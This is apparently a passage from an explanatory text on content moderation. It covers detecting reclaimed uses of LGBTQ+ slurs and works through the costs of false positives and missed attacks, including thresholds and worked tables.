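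Another option is to train a model to recognise reclaimed use. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes an entry in a competition on this task, covering slurs against LGBTQ+ people in several languages. Unlike most hate-speech datasets, a dataset with a separate "reclaimed" label rewards a model for distinguishing between texts that contain the same slur.

### Putting a price on each error

Suppose a platform has 1,000 messages that contain a slur, of which 700 are attacks and 300 are reclaimed uses. The platform tries a remedy that makes its model more cautious about flagging slurs.

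| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed uses wrongly flagged | 240 of 300 | 90 of 300 |
| Attacks missed | 35 of 700 | 105 of 700 |
| Total errors | 275 | 195 |
| Precision | 73% | 87% |
| Recall | 95% | 85% |

The remedy prevents 150 false positives but lets through 70 more attacks. Total errors fall by 80, but the total is a fair measure only if both kinds of error are equally bad. The next table gives a false positive a weight of 1 and varies the weight of a missed attack.

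| Cost of a missed attack | Total cost before | Total cost after | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 275 | 195 | Use the remedy |
| 2 | 310 | 300 | Use the remedy, narrowly |
| 5 | 415 | 615 | Keep the old model |

The two models cost the same when a missed attack is 150/70, or about 2.1, times as bad as a false positive.

That figure depends on who uses the platform. On a forum for LGBTQ+ people, perhaps 100 of the 1,000 messages are attacks and 900 are reclaimed uses. At the same error rates, the remedy prevents 450 false positives and misses 10 more attacks, so it is the better choice unless a missed attack is more than 45 times as bad as a false positive. A general-purpose site and a community forum could reasonably choose different models, even if they agree about how bad each error is.

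Dixon and colleagues pointed out that the harm from a false positive also depends on what the platform does with a flag. If moderators review every flagged message in the first example, the remedy shortens their queue from 905 messages to 685, but they won't see the 70 additional attacks it misses unless someone reports them.

A platform could also reduce false positives by raising the threshold, the score at which the old model flags a message. Suppose that raising it until only 90 reclaimed uses are flagged makes the old model miss 200 attacks. The remedy misses only 105, so it is better at telling attacks from reclaimed uses. If the old model would miss only 80 attacks at that setting, the remedy is worse than raising the threshold. Error rates reported at one fixed threshold aren't enough to tell these cases apart.
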